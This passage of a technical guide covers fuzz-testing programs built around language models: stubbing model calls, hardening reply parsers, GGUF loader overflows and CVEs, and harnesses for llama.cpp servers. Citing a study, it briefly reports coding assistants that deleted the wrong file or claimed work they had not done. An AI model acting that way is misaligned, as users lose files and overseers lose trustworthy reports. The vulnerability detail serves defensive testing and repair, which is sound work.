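| CarpetFuzz | Option rules extracted from manuals | 16.0% | 33 / 24 |
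| ProphetFuzz | Risky combinations that a language model predicts from manuals | 36.2% | 33 / 7 |
| ZigZagFuzz | Options listed in help screens | 21.8% | 25 / 18 |
| SelectFuzz | None | 57.9% | 3 / 0 |

CarpetFuzz found 18 vulnerabilities that PILOT and the other methods missed, some of them by systematically trying coordinates and rotation angles for an image tool. PILOT's coverage gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers derived its rules for choosing functions from 20 of the 33 programs on which they then measured it.

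Most of the added coverage came from the options. When the researchers ran each starting command once, a minimal set covered 1,446 branches on average. PILOT's files with a single fixed option covered 2,045, its options with minimal files covered 3,592, and both together covered 4,487. Its starting commands included boundary numbers such as −2,147,483,648 and deliberately invalid options to test error handling. Generating them cost $15.16 per program on average, so a tester can reasonably try the approach on a tool with many options. It doesn't help test how the program handles the model's reply, which is neither an option nor an input file.

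### Replacing the model with a stub

If a model call takes 500 milliseconds, one process completes two runs a second, or 172,800 a day. With a stub at 4,000 runs a second, it completes 345.6 million a day, which would take about five and a half years with the real model. The two-byte defect in the previous section, which AFL++ could find in about eight seconds with its best inputs, would take four and a half hours with the real model. *FuzzPilot* (2026) points out that model response time also limits the speed of fuzzers that ask a model for every mutation.

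The simplest stub replaces the function that calls the model, under the macro that AFL++'s compilers define:

```c
char *call_model(const char *prompt) {
#ifdef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
    return strdup(stub_reply);      /* no network and no model */
#else
    return send_request(prompt);
#endif
}
```

The fast stub also removes the network client from the test. A small local server that returns prepared replies would keep the client in the test, but if each exchange took 5 milliseconds, the speed would fall to 200 runs a second, or about 17 million a day. Most testers would do better to use the stub for the long run and the local server for a shorter run that covers slow replies, dropped connections and text that arrives in pieces.

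A stub returns whatever the tester prepared, so it can't show how a real model responds to a given prompt, and tests that use one can miss bugs that depend on the model's behaviour. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these bugs are. ("Harness" means the program around the model.) The study covers 3,037 reports that had attracted enough discussion to analyse, from Codex, Gemini CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them, the bug appeared only after the model behaved in a particular way.

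| What the model did | Bugs | Of these, crashes or hangs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 3 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument value | 62 | 20 |
| Replied in a format the parser did not expect | 49 | 21 |
| Took a valid action that the program mishandled | 23 | 18 |
| Made a false statement | 20 | 0 |
| Returned nothing | 12 | 4 |
| Produced or requested too much text for its context | 11 | 7 |
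| Used a tool or argument name that did not exist | 11 | 7 |

A fuzzer can easily imitate unexpected arguments, wrong formats, empty replies and invented names. These account for 134 of the 255 bugs, but only 52 of the 134 were crashes or hangs. A harness that checks only for crashes and hangs would miss the other 82. In one Gemini CLI case, the model wrote a commit message that contained backticks. The program passed the message through a shell, which treated the words in backticks as a command and dropped them from the message. Passing the message directly to Git, without a shell, would avoid this.

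A slower run with a small real model is worth adding whenever the tool gains support for a new model or its developers change the prompts. Of the 49 format bugs, 39 were in LangChain and CrewAI, whose users connect many different models to the same parser. If a model uses an unexpected format once in 1,000 replies, 3,000 calls have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and at 500 milliseconds each they take 25 minutes. If the tester saves every reply, the stub can return it later to reproduce the failure exactly.

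In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants with real models only. They took 400 reports of past failures in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and extracted 47 workflow patterns and 128 types of action, such as moving a file or undoing a change. They combined these into 647 tasks in a real code repository and ran each task once with each of five models. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 suspicious behaviours, and the researchers confirmed 642 of them by hand, a precision of 40.8%.

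The experiment consisted of about 3,200 runs. A fuzzer with a stubbed model completes that many in less than a second, but runs with a real model can reveal that an assistant deleted the wrong file or reported work it hadn't done. Someone must read the results, and about three in five of the flagged cases were false alarms. The models were small and from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

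### Treating the reply as fuzzed input

The reply parser is worth testing with its own harness because it reads text that the development team didn't write. Five kinds of bad reply cause most of the problems.

| Reply | How it can arise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated JSON | The answer reaches its length limit | Report an incomplete answer, and never act on part of one |
| Malformed tool call | A required argument is missing or has the wrong type | Check names, types and required fields before calling the tool |
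| Invalid UTF-8 | A piece of streamed text ends in the middle of a character | Keep the incomplete bytes until the next piece arrives |
| Terminal control codes | The model copies them from a file it has read | Remove them before printing |
| Enormous length | The model repeats itself, or no limit is set | Set a limit, and avoid algorithms that slow down sharply on long text |

CrewAI had a defect of the second kind. The model called a tool for asking a colleague a question but left out the colleague's name. The program stored the missing value as Python's `None`, and the tool then called a string function on it. The user received only Python's internal error message. Chen and colleagues found that programmers most often fixed such bugs by checking the call before running it.

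Control codes are a risk because a terminal interprets certain byte sequences as commands, for example to clear the screen or move the cursor. In the study of Linux utilities, an AI agent auditing a file-transfer program noticed that the program printed a remote server's replies directly to the terminal. A summariser that prints a model's reply unfiltered has the same weakness.

AFL++ favours short, fast inputs, so the harness needs to help produce long replies, for example by repeating the generated text a few thousand times before parsing it. One of the rewritten utilities in the same study handled text with line breaks acceptably but took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without any, because the time it spent on each word grew with the length of the text. Truncation is easier to test directly, by cutting a valid reply after each byte. A 2,000-byte reply gives 2,000 tests, which take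 half a second at 4,000 runs a second.

The following example is constructed. The summariser's prompt asks the model to put its summary between the words BEGIN and END, and this function extracts it:

```cpp
// Returns a copy of the summary, or nullptr if there is none.
char *extract_summary(const char *reply) {
    const char *start = strstr(reply, "BEGIN");
    const char *end   = strstr(reply, "END");
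    if (!start || !end) return nullptr;
    start += 5;                               // skip the word BEGIN

    size_t length = end - start;
    char *text = (char *)malloc(length + 1);
    memcpy(text, start, length);
    text[length] = '\0';
    return text;
}
```

The harness turns the generated bytes into a string, calls the function and checks that the summary contains no escape byte (hexadecimal `1b`), which begins most control codes:

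```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    std::string reply((const char *)data, size);
    char *text = extract_summary(reply.c_str());
    if (text && strchr(text, 0x1b)) abort();  // would reach the terminal
    free(text);
    return 0;
}
```

The tester saves one seed, `BEGIN The council voted to repair the bridge. END`, in a directory called `replies`, and puts the words BEGIN and END in a dictionary. These commands build the harness and start the run:

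```
AFL_USE_ASAN=1 afl-clang-fast++ -fsanitize=fuzzer -o reply_fuzz reply_fuzz.cpp
afl-fuzz -i replies -o findings -x words.dict -- ./reply_fuzz
```

The seed is 49 bytes long, so a dictionary word can be inserted in 50 places. Inserting END at the start crashes the program. A mutation that picks one of the two words and one of the 50 places at random has a 1 in 100 chance of making that insertion. The failing input shrinks to eight bytes, `ENDBEGIN`. The function finds END at position 0 and the start of the summary at position 8, so it computes a length of −8, which becomes 2^64 − 8 when stored as an unsigned 64-bit number. The allocation fails, and the program tries to copy the text to a null pointer.

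A real model could trigger the same defect with a reply such as "I will finish with END. BEGIN The council voted...". Tests that cover only well-formed and truncated replies would miss it, because the function correctly returns `nullptr` when the reply stops before END.

The escape check fails soon afterwards, when a mutation changes a byte of the summary to `1b`. The repaired function searches for END only after BEGIN, and copies only characters that are safe to print:

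```cpp
char *extract_summary(const char *reply) {
    const char *start = strstr(reply, "BEGIN");
    if (!start) return nullptr;
    start += 5;
    const char *end = strstr(start, "END");   // search after BEGIN
    if (!end) return nullptr;

    char *text = (char *)malloc(end - start + 1);
    if (!text) return nullptr;
    char *out = text;
    for (const char *p = start; p < end; p++) {
        unsigned char c = *p;
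        if ((c >= 0x20 && c != 0x7f) || c == '\n' || c == '\t') *out++ = c;
    }
    *out = '\0';
    return text;
}
```

The tester then reruns both failing inputs and keeps them as ordinary regression tests. The filter is still incomplete, because some terminals also accept a control character that UTF-8 encodes as two bytes, `c2 9b`. The filter would have to decode the text before removing that character.

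Crucible's harness for llama.cpp's tool-call parser, `chat-parser`, works in the same way.

### Tools written in Python, Go, Rust or JavaScript

A bad reply can still stop a tool written in a memory-safe language or silently damage the text. Each of the four languages in the table has a coverage-guided fuzzer. The last column shows what happens when a program shortens a reply to 200 units with the language's usual slice operation.

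| Language | Fuzzer | What it reports by default | Shortening a reply to 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Atheris | Uncaught exceptions | Works, since Python counts characters |
| Go | Built into `go test` | Panics and failed checks | Panics if the reply is under 200 bytes; otherwise may cut a character in half |
| Rust | cargo-fuzz | Panics and memory errors | Panics if the reply is under 200 bytes or byte 200 falls inside a character |
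| JavaScript | Jazzer.js | Uncaught exceptions | May cut an emoji in half without an error |

A Go or JavaScript harness needs an explicit check that the shortened text is still valid. Even without this check, a Rust fuzzer finds cuts in the middle of a character once a seed contains accented letters or emoji. The fix is to move the cut back to the nearest character boundary.

A Python harness for a reply parser is short:

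```python
import sys
import atheris

with atheris.instrument_imports():
    from summariser import parse_reply, ReplyError

def test_one_input(data):
    try:
        parse_reply(data)
    except ReplyError:
        pass                 # the documented way to reject a reply

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one_input)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

The harness passes raw bytes, because decoding them first with invalid characters replaced would hide any error in the program's own decoding. It ignores only the exception the developers intended for bad replies, so Atheris reports every other exception for the tester to judge. A typical find is a reply of 100,000 opening square brackets. Python's JSON library raises a `RecursionError` on it, which a handler for JSON syntax errors alone doesn't catch. Limiting the reply's length and using a broader handler around the parsing step would both help.

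Atheris records coverage only in Python code. If the program passes the reply to a C or C++ extension, as llama-cpp-python does, the tester has to rebuild the extension with Clang's coverage and sanitizer options and load the sanitizer's runtime library before Python starts. Otherwise the fuzzer gets no coverage feedback from the extension and may miss memory corruption there. It's often faster to fuzz the C++ library separately with AFL++ and use Atheris only for the layer that passes data between Python and C++.

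Developers of agent programs have begun to add such tests to their automated checks. Gorevski added two cargo-fuzz targets to ZeroClaw, an agent written in Rust (*fuzz_tool_params.rs*). One generates configuration files and the other the JSON parameters of tool calls. Each runs for 300 seconds a week, or a little over four hours a year, compared with 24 hours for a single run in the PILOT study. The weekly run is long enough to catch a newly introduced crash in a small parser, but a tester should first do at least one much longer run.

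Crashes are also a poor way to find bugs in the code that acts on the model's reply. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed tools that programs offer to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Suppose a tool's description says it reads files within a workspace, but the tool accepts a path that leads outside. It returns the file normally, and Atheris reports nothing. *ToFu* therefore used each tool's description to decide what its arguments mean and which of 74 security checks apply. A language model helped match checks to arguments, but it didn't decide whether a test had failed.

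When they could run a tool inside the fuzzer's process, they recorded its file, network and process operations and compared them with the tool's description. For other tools, they could only check whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused, which is weaker evidence that anything harmful happened. They verified bugs in 343 of 3,405 tools, about one in ten, and these were on 118 of 273 servers.

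The summariser's tester can apply the same idea by adding a check to the harness. If the program lets the model suggest a name for the saved summary, the harness resolves the file's full path before the program writes it, and aborts if the path is outside the output folder. The developer can fix the bug by making the program do the same check and refuse to write the file.

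## Testing the code that loads model files

The server behind the summariser loads its model from a file, which the user has often downloaded from a stranger. For llama.cpp and Ollama, this is normally a GGUF file. The loader is well suited to fuzzing because it needs no network, forward pass or random numbers. The main obstacle is that many numbers in the file must be consistent with one another, and a random edit usually changes only one of them.

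### A GGUF file, field by field

Debian's *gguf.md* is the copy of the GGUF specification that the Linux distribution ships with ggml, the library in which llama.cpp keeps its file parser and arithmetic. A file has a header, metadata pairs, tensor descriptions and finally the data. A tensor is an array of numbers with up to four dimensions, and a model's weights consist of many of them. This constructed file has one metadata pair and one small tensor, and is 256 bytes long:

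| First byte | Field | Value | What the loader does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marker | `GGUF` | Rejects the file if it differs |
| 4 | Version | 3 | Rejects versions it doesn't support |
| 8 | Tensor count | 1 | Reads this many tensor descriptions |
| 16 | Metadata count | 1 | Reads this many pairs |
| 24 | Key length | 20 | Reserves and reads this many bytes |
| 32 | Key | `general.architecture` | Looks up settings by this name |
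| 52 | Value type | 8 (text) | Chooses how to read the value |
| 56 | Value length | 5 | Reserves and reads this many bytes |
| 64 | Value | `llama` | Chooses the code that builds the model |
| 69 | Name length | 17 | Reserves and reads this many bytes |
| 77 | Tensor name | `token_embd.weight` | Looks up the tensor by this name |
| 94 | Number of dimensions | 2 | Reads this many dimensions |
| 98 | Dimensions | 4 and 8 | Computes the tensor's size |
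| 114 | Number type | 0 (32-bit float) | Computes the tensor's size |
| 118 | Offset | 0 | Finds the tensor within the data |
| 126 | Padding | Two zero bytes | Skips it |
| 128 | Data | 32 numbers | Copies 128 bytes |

The tensor has 4 × 8 numbers of 4 bytes each, which makes 128 bytes. Most published GGUF files contain quantised weights, which use fewer bits per number, and the loader calculates their size in blocks. The type Q4_0, for example, packs 32 numbers into an 18-byte block, so the loader multiplies the number of blocks by 18.

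A metadata value can also be an array, which has its own element type and count. A vocabulary is an array of strings, each with its own length field. The data section and each tensor must begin at a multiple of the value set by the metadata key `general.alignment`. The default is 32, which is why the example has padding up to byte 128.

### How a tensor's size can wrap round

In the example file, the second dimension is in bytes 106 to 113. Flipping one bit in byte 113 changes it from 8 to 2^60 + 8, and the tensor's size then wraps round in a 64-bit integer:

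| Step | Original file | Changed file, exact | Changed file, in 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes × first dimension | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Result × second dimension | 128 | 2^64 + 128 | 128 |

The loader still computes a size of 128 bytes, which matches the data in the file, but the shape it records has more than 4.6 × 10^18 elements. Any later code that relies on that shape will read or write far outside the 128-byte buffer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes this type of overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, the llama.cpp function that computes a tensor's size.

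Checking the number of elements is not enough. Firefox has its own copy of llama.cpp's parser, and the 2025 version on Searchfox, a website for browsing source code, requires the number of elements to stay below 2^63 − 1. The changed tensor has only 2^62 + 32, so it passes. The loader also has to check the number of bytes, and it has to do so by division:

```c
// Useless: the product has already wrapped before the comparison.
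if (blocks * bytes_per_block > SIZE_MAX) return ERROR;

// Correct: the division cannot wrap.
if (blocks > SIZE_MAX / bytes_per_block) return ERROR;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is 2^64 − 1 on a 64-bit machine. Dividing it by 4 gives 2^62 − 1, so the second check rejects the changed tensor. llama.cpp's parser now has such a check.

Additions can overflow too, and llama.cpp's developers needed three fixes to protect them all. The July 2025 fix for the integer overflow in the GGUF parser protected the running total of all tensor sizes. Version b7824 protected the size of a single tensor, and version b8146 protected the sum of the running total and the memory for the tensors' descriptions. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, reports that the defect fixed in b8146 let the loader write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer, and that the 2025 fix "overlooked some areas". Crucible's timeline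 places the single-tensor defect last, but its fix has a lower build number than b8146 and therefore came earlier.

The 2025 copy in Firefox has only the guard on the running total. Developers who copy a parser have to copy its later fixes too, and they should fuzz the copy they ship.

A guard can also contain a defect of its own. To limit the number of elements, the copy in Firefox divides 2^63 − 1 by the second dimension, after checking only that the dimension isn't negative. If it is zero, the division crashes the program on an x86 processor. llama.cpp's own parser still had this defect after the fix in b8146. Rejecting zero before dividing prevents this. AFL++ can find the crash in seconds, because flipping one bit turns the 8 in the example file into 0.

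A single flipped bit can also cause the overflow, but AFL++ would discard the mutated file because it neither crashes the loader nor reaches a new edge.

### Harnesses of increasing depth

The harness can detect the overflow itself by computing each size again in 128-bit arithmetic. This constructed harness uses llama.cpp's internal parsing function, which accepts an open file:

```cpp
#include <cstdio>
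#include <cstdlib>
#include "ggml.h"
#include "ggml-impl.h"      // declares gguf_init_from_file_impl
#include "gguf.h"

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    FILE *file = fmemopen((void *)data, size, "rb");  // bytes as a file
    if (!file) return 0;

    ggml_context *tensors = nullptr;
    gguf_init_params params = { /* no_alloc */ true, &tensors };
    gguf_context *model = gguf_init_from_file_impl(file, params);

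    if (model) {
        for (ggml_tensor *t = ggml_get_first_tensor(tensors); t;
             t = ggml_get_next_tensor(tensors, t)) {
            unsigned __int128 bytes = ggml_type_size(t->type);
            for (int i = 0; i < GGML_MAX_DIMS; i++) bytes *= t->ne[i];
            bytes /= ggml_blck_size(t->type);
            if (bytes != ggml_nbytes(t)) abort();     // the size wrapped
        }
        gguf_free(model);
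        ggml_free(tensors);
    }
    fclose(file);
    return 0;
}
```

With `no_alloc` set to `true`, the parser reads everything up to the data section but doesn't reserve memory for the weights. Setting it to `false` makes the parser load the weights as well. Even then, the test differs from real use because `fmemopen` doesn't allow seeking past the end of its buffer, whereas a file on disk does. Tests of unusual alignments therefore need a real temporary file.

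Crucible has separate loader harnesses for different depths:

| Harness | Code it runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Header, metadata and tensor descriptions | Reserving memory and reading weights |
| Deep | The same, then reserves memory and reads the weights | How the program interprets the metadata |
| Model | Full loading, including the choice of architecture and its settings | The forward pass |
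| Quantisation | Routines that compress and expand weights | Everything that happens before them in a real load |
| Dequantisation | Only the routines that expand weights | The same |

Crucible recommends starting with the shallow harness, which is fast and tests most of the fields in the table above. The deep harness is better for wrong buffer sizes and offsets. Neither harness interprets metadata keys, so both accept a file that declares two layers but describes three, and only the full loading code can mishandle it. Vision and audio models have their own loading code in llama.cpp, so Crucible tests it with another harness.

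The harnesses for quantisation routines skip the file format and take raw bytes, up to 4,096 in the quantisation harness. This lets AFL++ or libFuzzer directly test arithmetic that it would rarely reach through a whole file. However, a crash found this way may be impossible when the software loads a real file. For example, a harness that passes 33 numbers to a routine that works in blocks of 32 breaks a rule that the GGUF parser enforces. The tester should build a complete file around the failing data and load it before reporting the defect.

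Memory exhaustion is the main practical problem in the deeper harnesses. Firefox's copy of the parser reserves memory for every declared tensor description before it reads the first one. If each description takes about 350 bytes, a 24-byte header that declares 100 million tensors makes the parser request 35 GB. The operating system may then kill the fuzzer, ending the run without a useful result.

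Crucible's deep and model harnesses therefore reject any input that declares more than 10,000 tensors or 10,000 metadata pairs. At 350 bytes each, 10,000 descriptions take only 3.5 MB. With this cap, the two harnesses miss defects that need a very large count, so the shallow harness, which has no cap, has to cover those.

A cap on file size doesn't limit the tensor dimensions a file can declare. A 256-byte file can declare one tensor of 100 GB, and when llama.cpp's parser loads the data, it reserves the memory before comparing the declared size with the length of the file. Comparing the sizes first would fix the problem.

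For the model harness, Crucible suggests an 8 GB memory limit and a sanitizer setting that makes an oversized memory request fail instead of stopping the program. Its suggested settings also turn off leak detection, so a separate run should check whether the loader frees its memory after an error.

A tester can check a new harness by running it on an old version of the software with a known defect. Crucible has a harness meant to rediscover a string-length overflow from January 2024, but builds it against version b3561, which dates from August 2024, about half a year after the fix. A tester should use a version from before the fix instead.

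### Mutations that keep the fields consistent

Suppose AFL++ is mutating a 512-byte file with a small vocabulary, and adding one more word would reach new code. GGUF stores the words in one array and their scores in another, so both counts have to rise by one. A random edit to one byte has a 1 in 131,072 chance of raising a given count by one. A mutant with two such edits has about a 1 in 8.6 billion chance of raising both, so at 4,000 runs a second AFL++ would need 25 days on average to produce one that does. Edits that add a small number are more likely to succeed, but the mutant also needs the new word, its length and its score in the right places.

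Coverage feedback gives little help with the intermediate changes. If only the first count changes, the loader treats the next metadata pair as a word, reads on from the wrong position and stops at an error that AFL++ has already triggered. CmpLog helps with tensor offsets, because the loader compares each offset with the total size of the earlier tensors. It doesn't help with a string's length, because the loader just reads as many bytes as the length specifies.

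A structure-aware mutator is a custom mutator that works on the parsed file instead of its bytes:

1. It parses the input into metadata pairs, tensor descriptions and data.
2. It changes one item, for example by adding a word to the vocabulary, removing a tensor or setting a dimension to a boundary value.
3. It writes the file again with correct lengths, counts and padding.
4. In some of the mutants, it then makes one field wrong on purpose.

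The last step is to test the checks that protect the loader. Crucible's GGUF library has a function that sets both header counts to the actual number of entries, and another that writes the file with proper padding. Its mutator can also create contradictions, such as an offset beyond the end of the data. Most of Crucible's GGUF harnesses have two versions, one that uses this mutator and one that makes ordinary byte edits.

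Errors in the mutator can waste a whole run. The GGUF specification assigns type number 8 to strings and 9 to arrays, but Crucible's *GGUF Format* lists them as 9 and 10. If a mutator used the numbers in that table, the loader would read every string as an array and reject nearly every file. Before a long run, the tester should pass some valid files through the mutator unchanged and check that the loader still accepts them.

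Files written by hand can have the same problem. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), a report on the oss-security mailing list, includes a sample file meant to demonstrate a missing limit on the alignment. The key `general.alignment` has 17 characters, but the sample gives its length as 16. The loader therefore reads the final "t" as part of the value's type, gets 1,652 as the type and rejects the file. Correcting the length would not make the sample work, because it labels the alignment as a floating-point number and llama.cpp stops the process when that field isn't an unsigned 32-bit integer.

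### Known loader defects, by missing check

In early 2024, the loader in ggml multiplied numbers from a model file without checking for overflow. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, a post for the data company Databricks, described six defects, five of them buffer overflows on the heap, the memory that a program reserves while it runs. Each metadata pair took 48 bytes. If a file declared about 384 quadrillion pairs, the total exceeded 2^64 by 224 bytes, so the loader reserved only 224 bytes, enough for four pairs, and then kept writing past the end of that space.

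The tensor count and the array lengths had the same defect. For strings, the defect was instead that the loader added 1 to the declared length, which turned the largest possible length into 0. The sixth defect was that the loader used a type number as an index into a table without checking its range.

Archibald reported the defects on 23 January, and the developers merged the fixes on 29 January. Crucible credits Francesco Benvenuto of Cisco Talos with five similar findings in the same month. One was a missing limit on the number of dimensions, so the code wrote past the end of a four-element array when a tensor had more than four dimensions.

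Other defects come from two metadata fields that the program never compares. Gerste (2025), in *Lethal Language Models*, a conference talk, showed one in Ollama's C++ code for a vision model. The file contained the number of blocks in the model and a list of selected block numbers. The program created a list with one true-or-false entry per block, then marked each selected entry as true without checking that it existed. The missing check is short:

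```cpp
if (index >= block_count) return ERROR;
```

AddressSanitizer catches this defect only if the block number is large enough. In the GNU C++ library, such a list stores 64 entries in 8 bytes. If the model has one block, block numbers from 1 to 63 are invalid but still fall within those 8 bytes. Compiling the harness with `_GLIBCXX_ASSERTIONS` makes recent versions of the library check every index. The shallow and deep harnesses can't find the defect because only the vision loader reads these two fields.

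GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) records a defect in Ollama from May 2026. Ollama did not check the tensor offsets and sizes declared in a model file against the file's length, so it accepted files in which they went beyond the end. When it quantised such a model, it read past the end of a buffer and copied other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords for other services and users' conversations.

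The Hacker News attributes the failure to Go's `unsafe` package, which lets programmers bypass the language's usual array checks. For example, if the code tells Go to treat memory that holds only 100 numbers as an array of 1,000, Go checks each access against 1,000. Comparing the declared size with the available bytes before creating the array prevents this, and version 0.17.1 contains the fix.

A Go fuzzer may miss an out-of-bounds read through an unsafe pointer because the program often continues normally. Go's `-race` and `-asan` build options add checks for unsafe conversions, and the harness can also report any file that the loader accepts even though a tensor extends past the end of the file.

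Some defects are impractical to find by fuzzing. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes how llama.cpp converted the length of a vocabulary word to a signed 32-bit integer before checking it against the buffer size. A length of 2^31 or more could become negative and pass the check. But a word that long requires a file of at least 2 GB, and fuzzers normally work with inputs of a few kilobytes. Someone reading the code could spot the conversion much more easily. Version b5662 contains the fix.

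The Openwall advisory came from such a reading by an AI agent. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, audited llama.cpp's GGUF parsers and reported six problems on 15 May 2026. Some were real gaps. For instance, the C++ parser limits a tensor to four dimensions, but the Python reader had no such limit. The C++ parser also had no upper limit on the alignment, and the advisory proposes 1,048,576.

The advisory rates the missing alignment limit as critical, which seems too high for 64-bit machines. There the parser moves to a position past the end of the file and finds no data to read, so the flaw would cause harm only if later code used that position without checking it.

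Several of the other requested checks already existed. The parser rejects a block size of zero before dividing by it. It also compares each string's length with the number of bytes left in the file, so a tiny file can't make the parser reserve a gigabyte for a string. A developer who receives a report like this should test each claim with a file that reaches the code in question.

A failed check can also be a defect if it stops the whole program. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) lists an assertion in the function that reads GGUF fields, in version b5693 and earlier. A failed assertion stops the process before it can damage memory, but a server that loads files for many users should return an error and keep running.

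Fuzzing found only some of these defects. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found their oversized metadata field in Ollama by fuzzing. A code audit found the six problems in the Openwall advisory. Tokarev and Itach found theirs in llama.cpp by reading code, and they compare that work to their company's research on the Ollama over-read. Archibald and Gerste do not say how they found their defects.

Crucible calls the repeated incomplete fixes in the GGUF parser the strongest argument for structure-aware fuzzing over manual audits, but its evidence doesn't go that far. It lists mutations that should trigger each old defect but doesn't report finding the overflows that way. The incomplete fixes do support a recommendation that developers who fix one size calculation also review the others by hand and add a check like the 128-bit one above to the harness.

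### Other model file formats

ONNX files describe a model's operations as well as its weights, in a binary encoding called protobuf. A harness for ONNX Runtime therefore tests the decoder, the code that builds the graph of operations and the code that optimises it. Crucible's ONNX harness is labelled experimental because the project already does extensive fuzzing internally. A safetensors file is simpler and contains a JSON header followed by the raw weights. The loader mainly has to check the header's length, the JSON, and whether each tensor's shape, type and position are consistent. GGUF's overflow and range checks also apply to safetensors, and a structure-aware mutator is easier to write.

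PyTorch's older `.pt` and `.pth` files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file can make Python call functions while loading it, so a malicious file can run code even if the loader has no defects. A fuzzer can still find memory errors in the ZIP container around the pickle data, but fixing them doesn't make an untrusted file safe. Distributing the weights in a data-only format, such as safetensors, avoids this problem.

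## Testing how a model server handles a single request

A model server loads its model file, then answers requests until someone stops it. AFL++ works best with a program that reads one input, exits and restarts quickly. If a tester compiles llama.cpp's server with AFL++ and starts a run, the server opens a network port, ignores the standard input where AFL++ puts its data, and never exits, so AFL++ counts every run as a hang.

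Restarting the server for each request is also slow. Reading a 4 GB model from a disk that delivers 2 GB a second takes two seconds, which limits testing to 43,200 runs a day. Keeping the server running avoids the reloading, but cached prompts and stored objects then carry over from one request to the next, as leftover state does in persistent mode.

### Three ways in

The speeds in the table are rough guides and assume a stub model.

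| Method | Code it tests | Requests per second | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the request handler directly | The handler and everything it calls | Thousands | A function takes the request body as a string |
| Replace the network socket | The same, plus the code that splits the stream into messages | Hundreds to thousands | One function serves a whole connection |
| Send real HTTP requests | Everything, including routing and authentication | Tens to hundreds | The tester can't easily separate the handler from the server |

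Crucible's harness for llama.cpp's HTTP server calls the handler functions directly but still needs a model file. A file that contains only a vocabulary is enough for the tokenizer, but the chat code also needs a chat template. If the file has none, the harness silently skips the chat code during fuzzing and reports an error only when the tester replays an input. A tester could run the harness for days without testing the chat endpoint. Checking after a few minutes that the coverage includes the chat functions would catch this problem early.

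The socket method is simplest when a function accepts an open connection as an argument, because the harness can pass it one end of a local connection. For other servers, AFL++ includes a library that makes the server read from standard input when it tries to accept a connection. This library works poorly with servers built on `epoll`, the Linux facility for watching many connections at once, because AFL++ supplies standard input from an ordinary file and `epoll` does not support ordinary files.

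Fuzzers usually generate HTTP requests from a schema. vLLM uses FastAPI, a Python web framework that publishes a machine-readable schema of the server's endpoints, fields and types. A tool such as Schemathesis reads that schema and generates requests that are valid except for, say, one negative number. If a request has ten numeric fields and the tester wants to try eight boundary values in each, changing two fields at a time takes 2,880 requests (45 pairs of fields × 64 combinations of values), or about a minute at 50 requests a second.

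A tool that sends requests over HTTP without coverage feedback gets only status codes, response times and lost connections. A Python harness can add feedback by calling the web application inside the Atheris process, without a network. For a C++ server, the tester can put the request generator in an AFL++ custom mutator, run it with the direct harness, and then send the inputs that AFL++ saves to the real server over HTTP. This replay also tests the parts that the direct harness skips. At 50 requests a second, 5,000 saved inputs take 100 seconds.

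### Rohlf's harness for llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has a second, optional server that lets one machine do part of a model's computation for another. The client sends it remote procedure calls (RPCs), which are messages asking it to reserve memory, store a tensor or run a list of operations. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, noticed that Google's public fuzzing of llama.cpp did not cover this server and wrote a libFuzzer harness for it.

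Each message has a one-byte command number, an eight-byte length and a body. The server's main function takes a connection and processes messages in a loop until the connection ends. This is a shortened version of the harness, with a size limit added:

```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size > 65536) return 0;          // must fit in the socket's buffer
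    int ends[2];
    if (socketpair(AF_UNIX, SOCK_STREAM, 0, ends) != 0) return 0;

    uint8_t hello[9] = { 14 };           // command 14, length 0
    write(ends[1], hello, sizeof hello);
    write(ends[1], data, size);
    shutdown(ends[1], SHUT_WR);          // nothing more will arrive

    serve_client(backend, ends[0]);      // returns at end-of-file
    close(ends[0]);
    close(ends[1]);
    return 0;
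}
```

`socketpair` creates two connected sockets inside the process. The harness writes to one and gives the other to the server. The server rejects any client whose first message isn't a HELLO greeting, so the harness always sends one before the generated bytes. Calling `shutdown` marks the end of the data. Without it, the server would wait for another message and the run would never finish.

The harness needs the size limit because it writes the whole input before the server starts reading. A local socket on Linux holds roughly 200 KB by default, and a larger write would block forever. Replies can also fill the buffer in the other direction, so a harness that requests large replies needs a separate thread to read them.

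Rohlf loaded the computation backends once, before the first test, and used only the CPU. With Apple's GPU backend switched on, fuzzing froze the computer and made it reboot several times.

The harness crashed immediately for two reasons, and both had to be fixed before it could test anything deeper. One was that the generated messages were in the wrong order. A client normally asks the server to reserve a buffer, receives an identifier for it and includes that identifier in later messages. Four commands that read, write or copy tensors used a null pointer when the identifier was missing or wrong. Rohlf proposed a fix that checks for this.

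The identifier was also the buffer's memory address, which the server should not reveal to clients. Rohlf proposed using random numbers instead, with a table on the server that maps each number to its buffer. OpenAI's o4-mini model, which Rohlf used to speed up the analysis, had not detected the problem.

The other reason was that, for messages of variable length, the server read the declared length and reserved that much memory before any of the body arrived. A random eight-byte length almost always exceeds 2^31, so nearly every such message ended the run. The server caught failed allocations, but by default libFuzzer stops at any single allocation of more than 2 GB, before the server's error handling can run.

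Rohlf's remedy was a fixed upper limit on the length. This lets the fuzzer continue, but the limit may be too low for real use because tensors can be very large. A production server could instead read the body in pieces and enlarge the buffer as the data arrives, so a short message that declares 2 GB would make it allocate memory for only one small piece.

### Later defects in the same server

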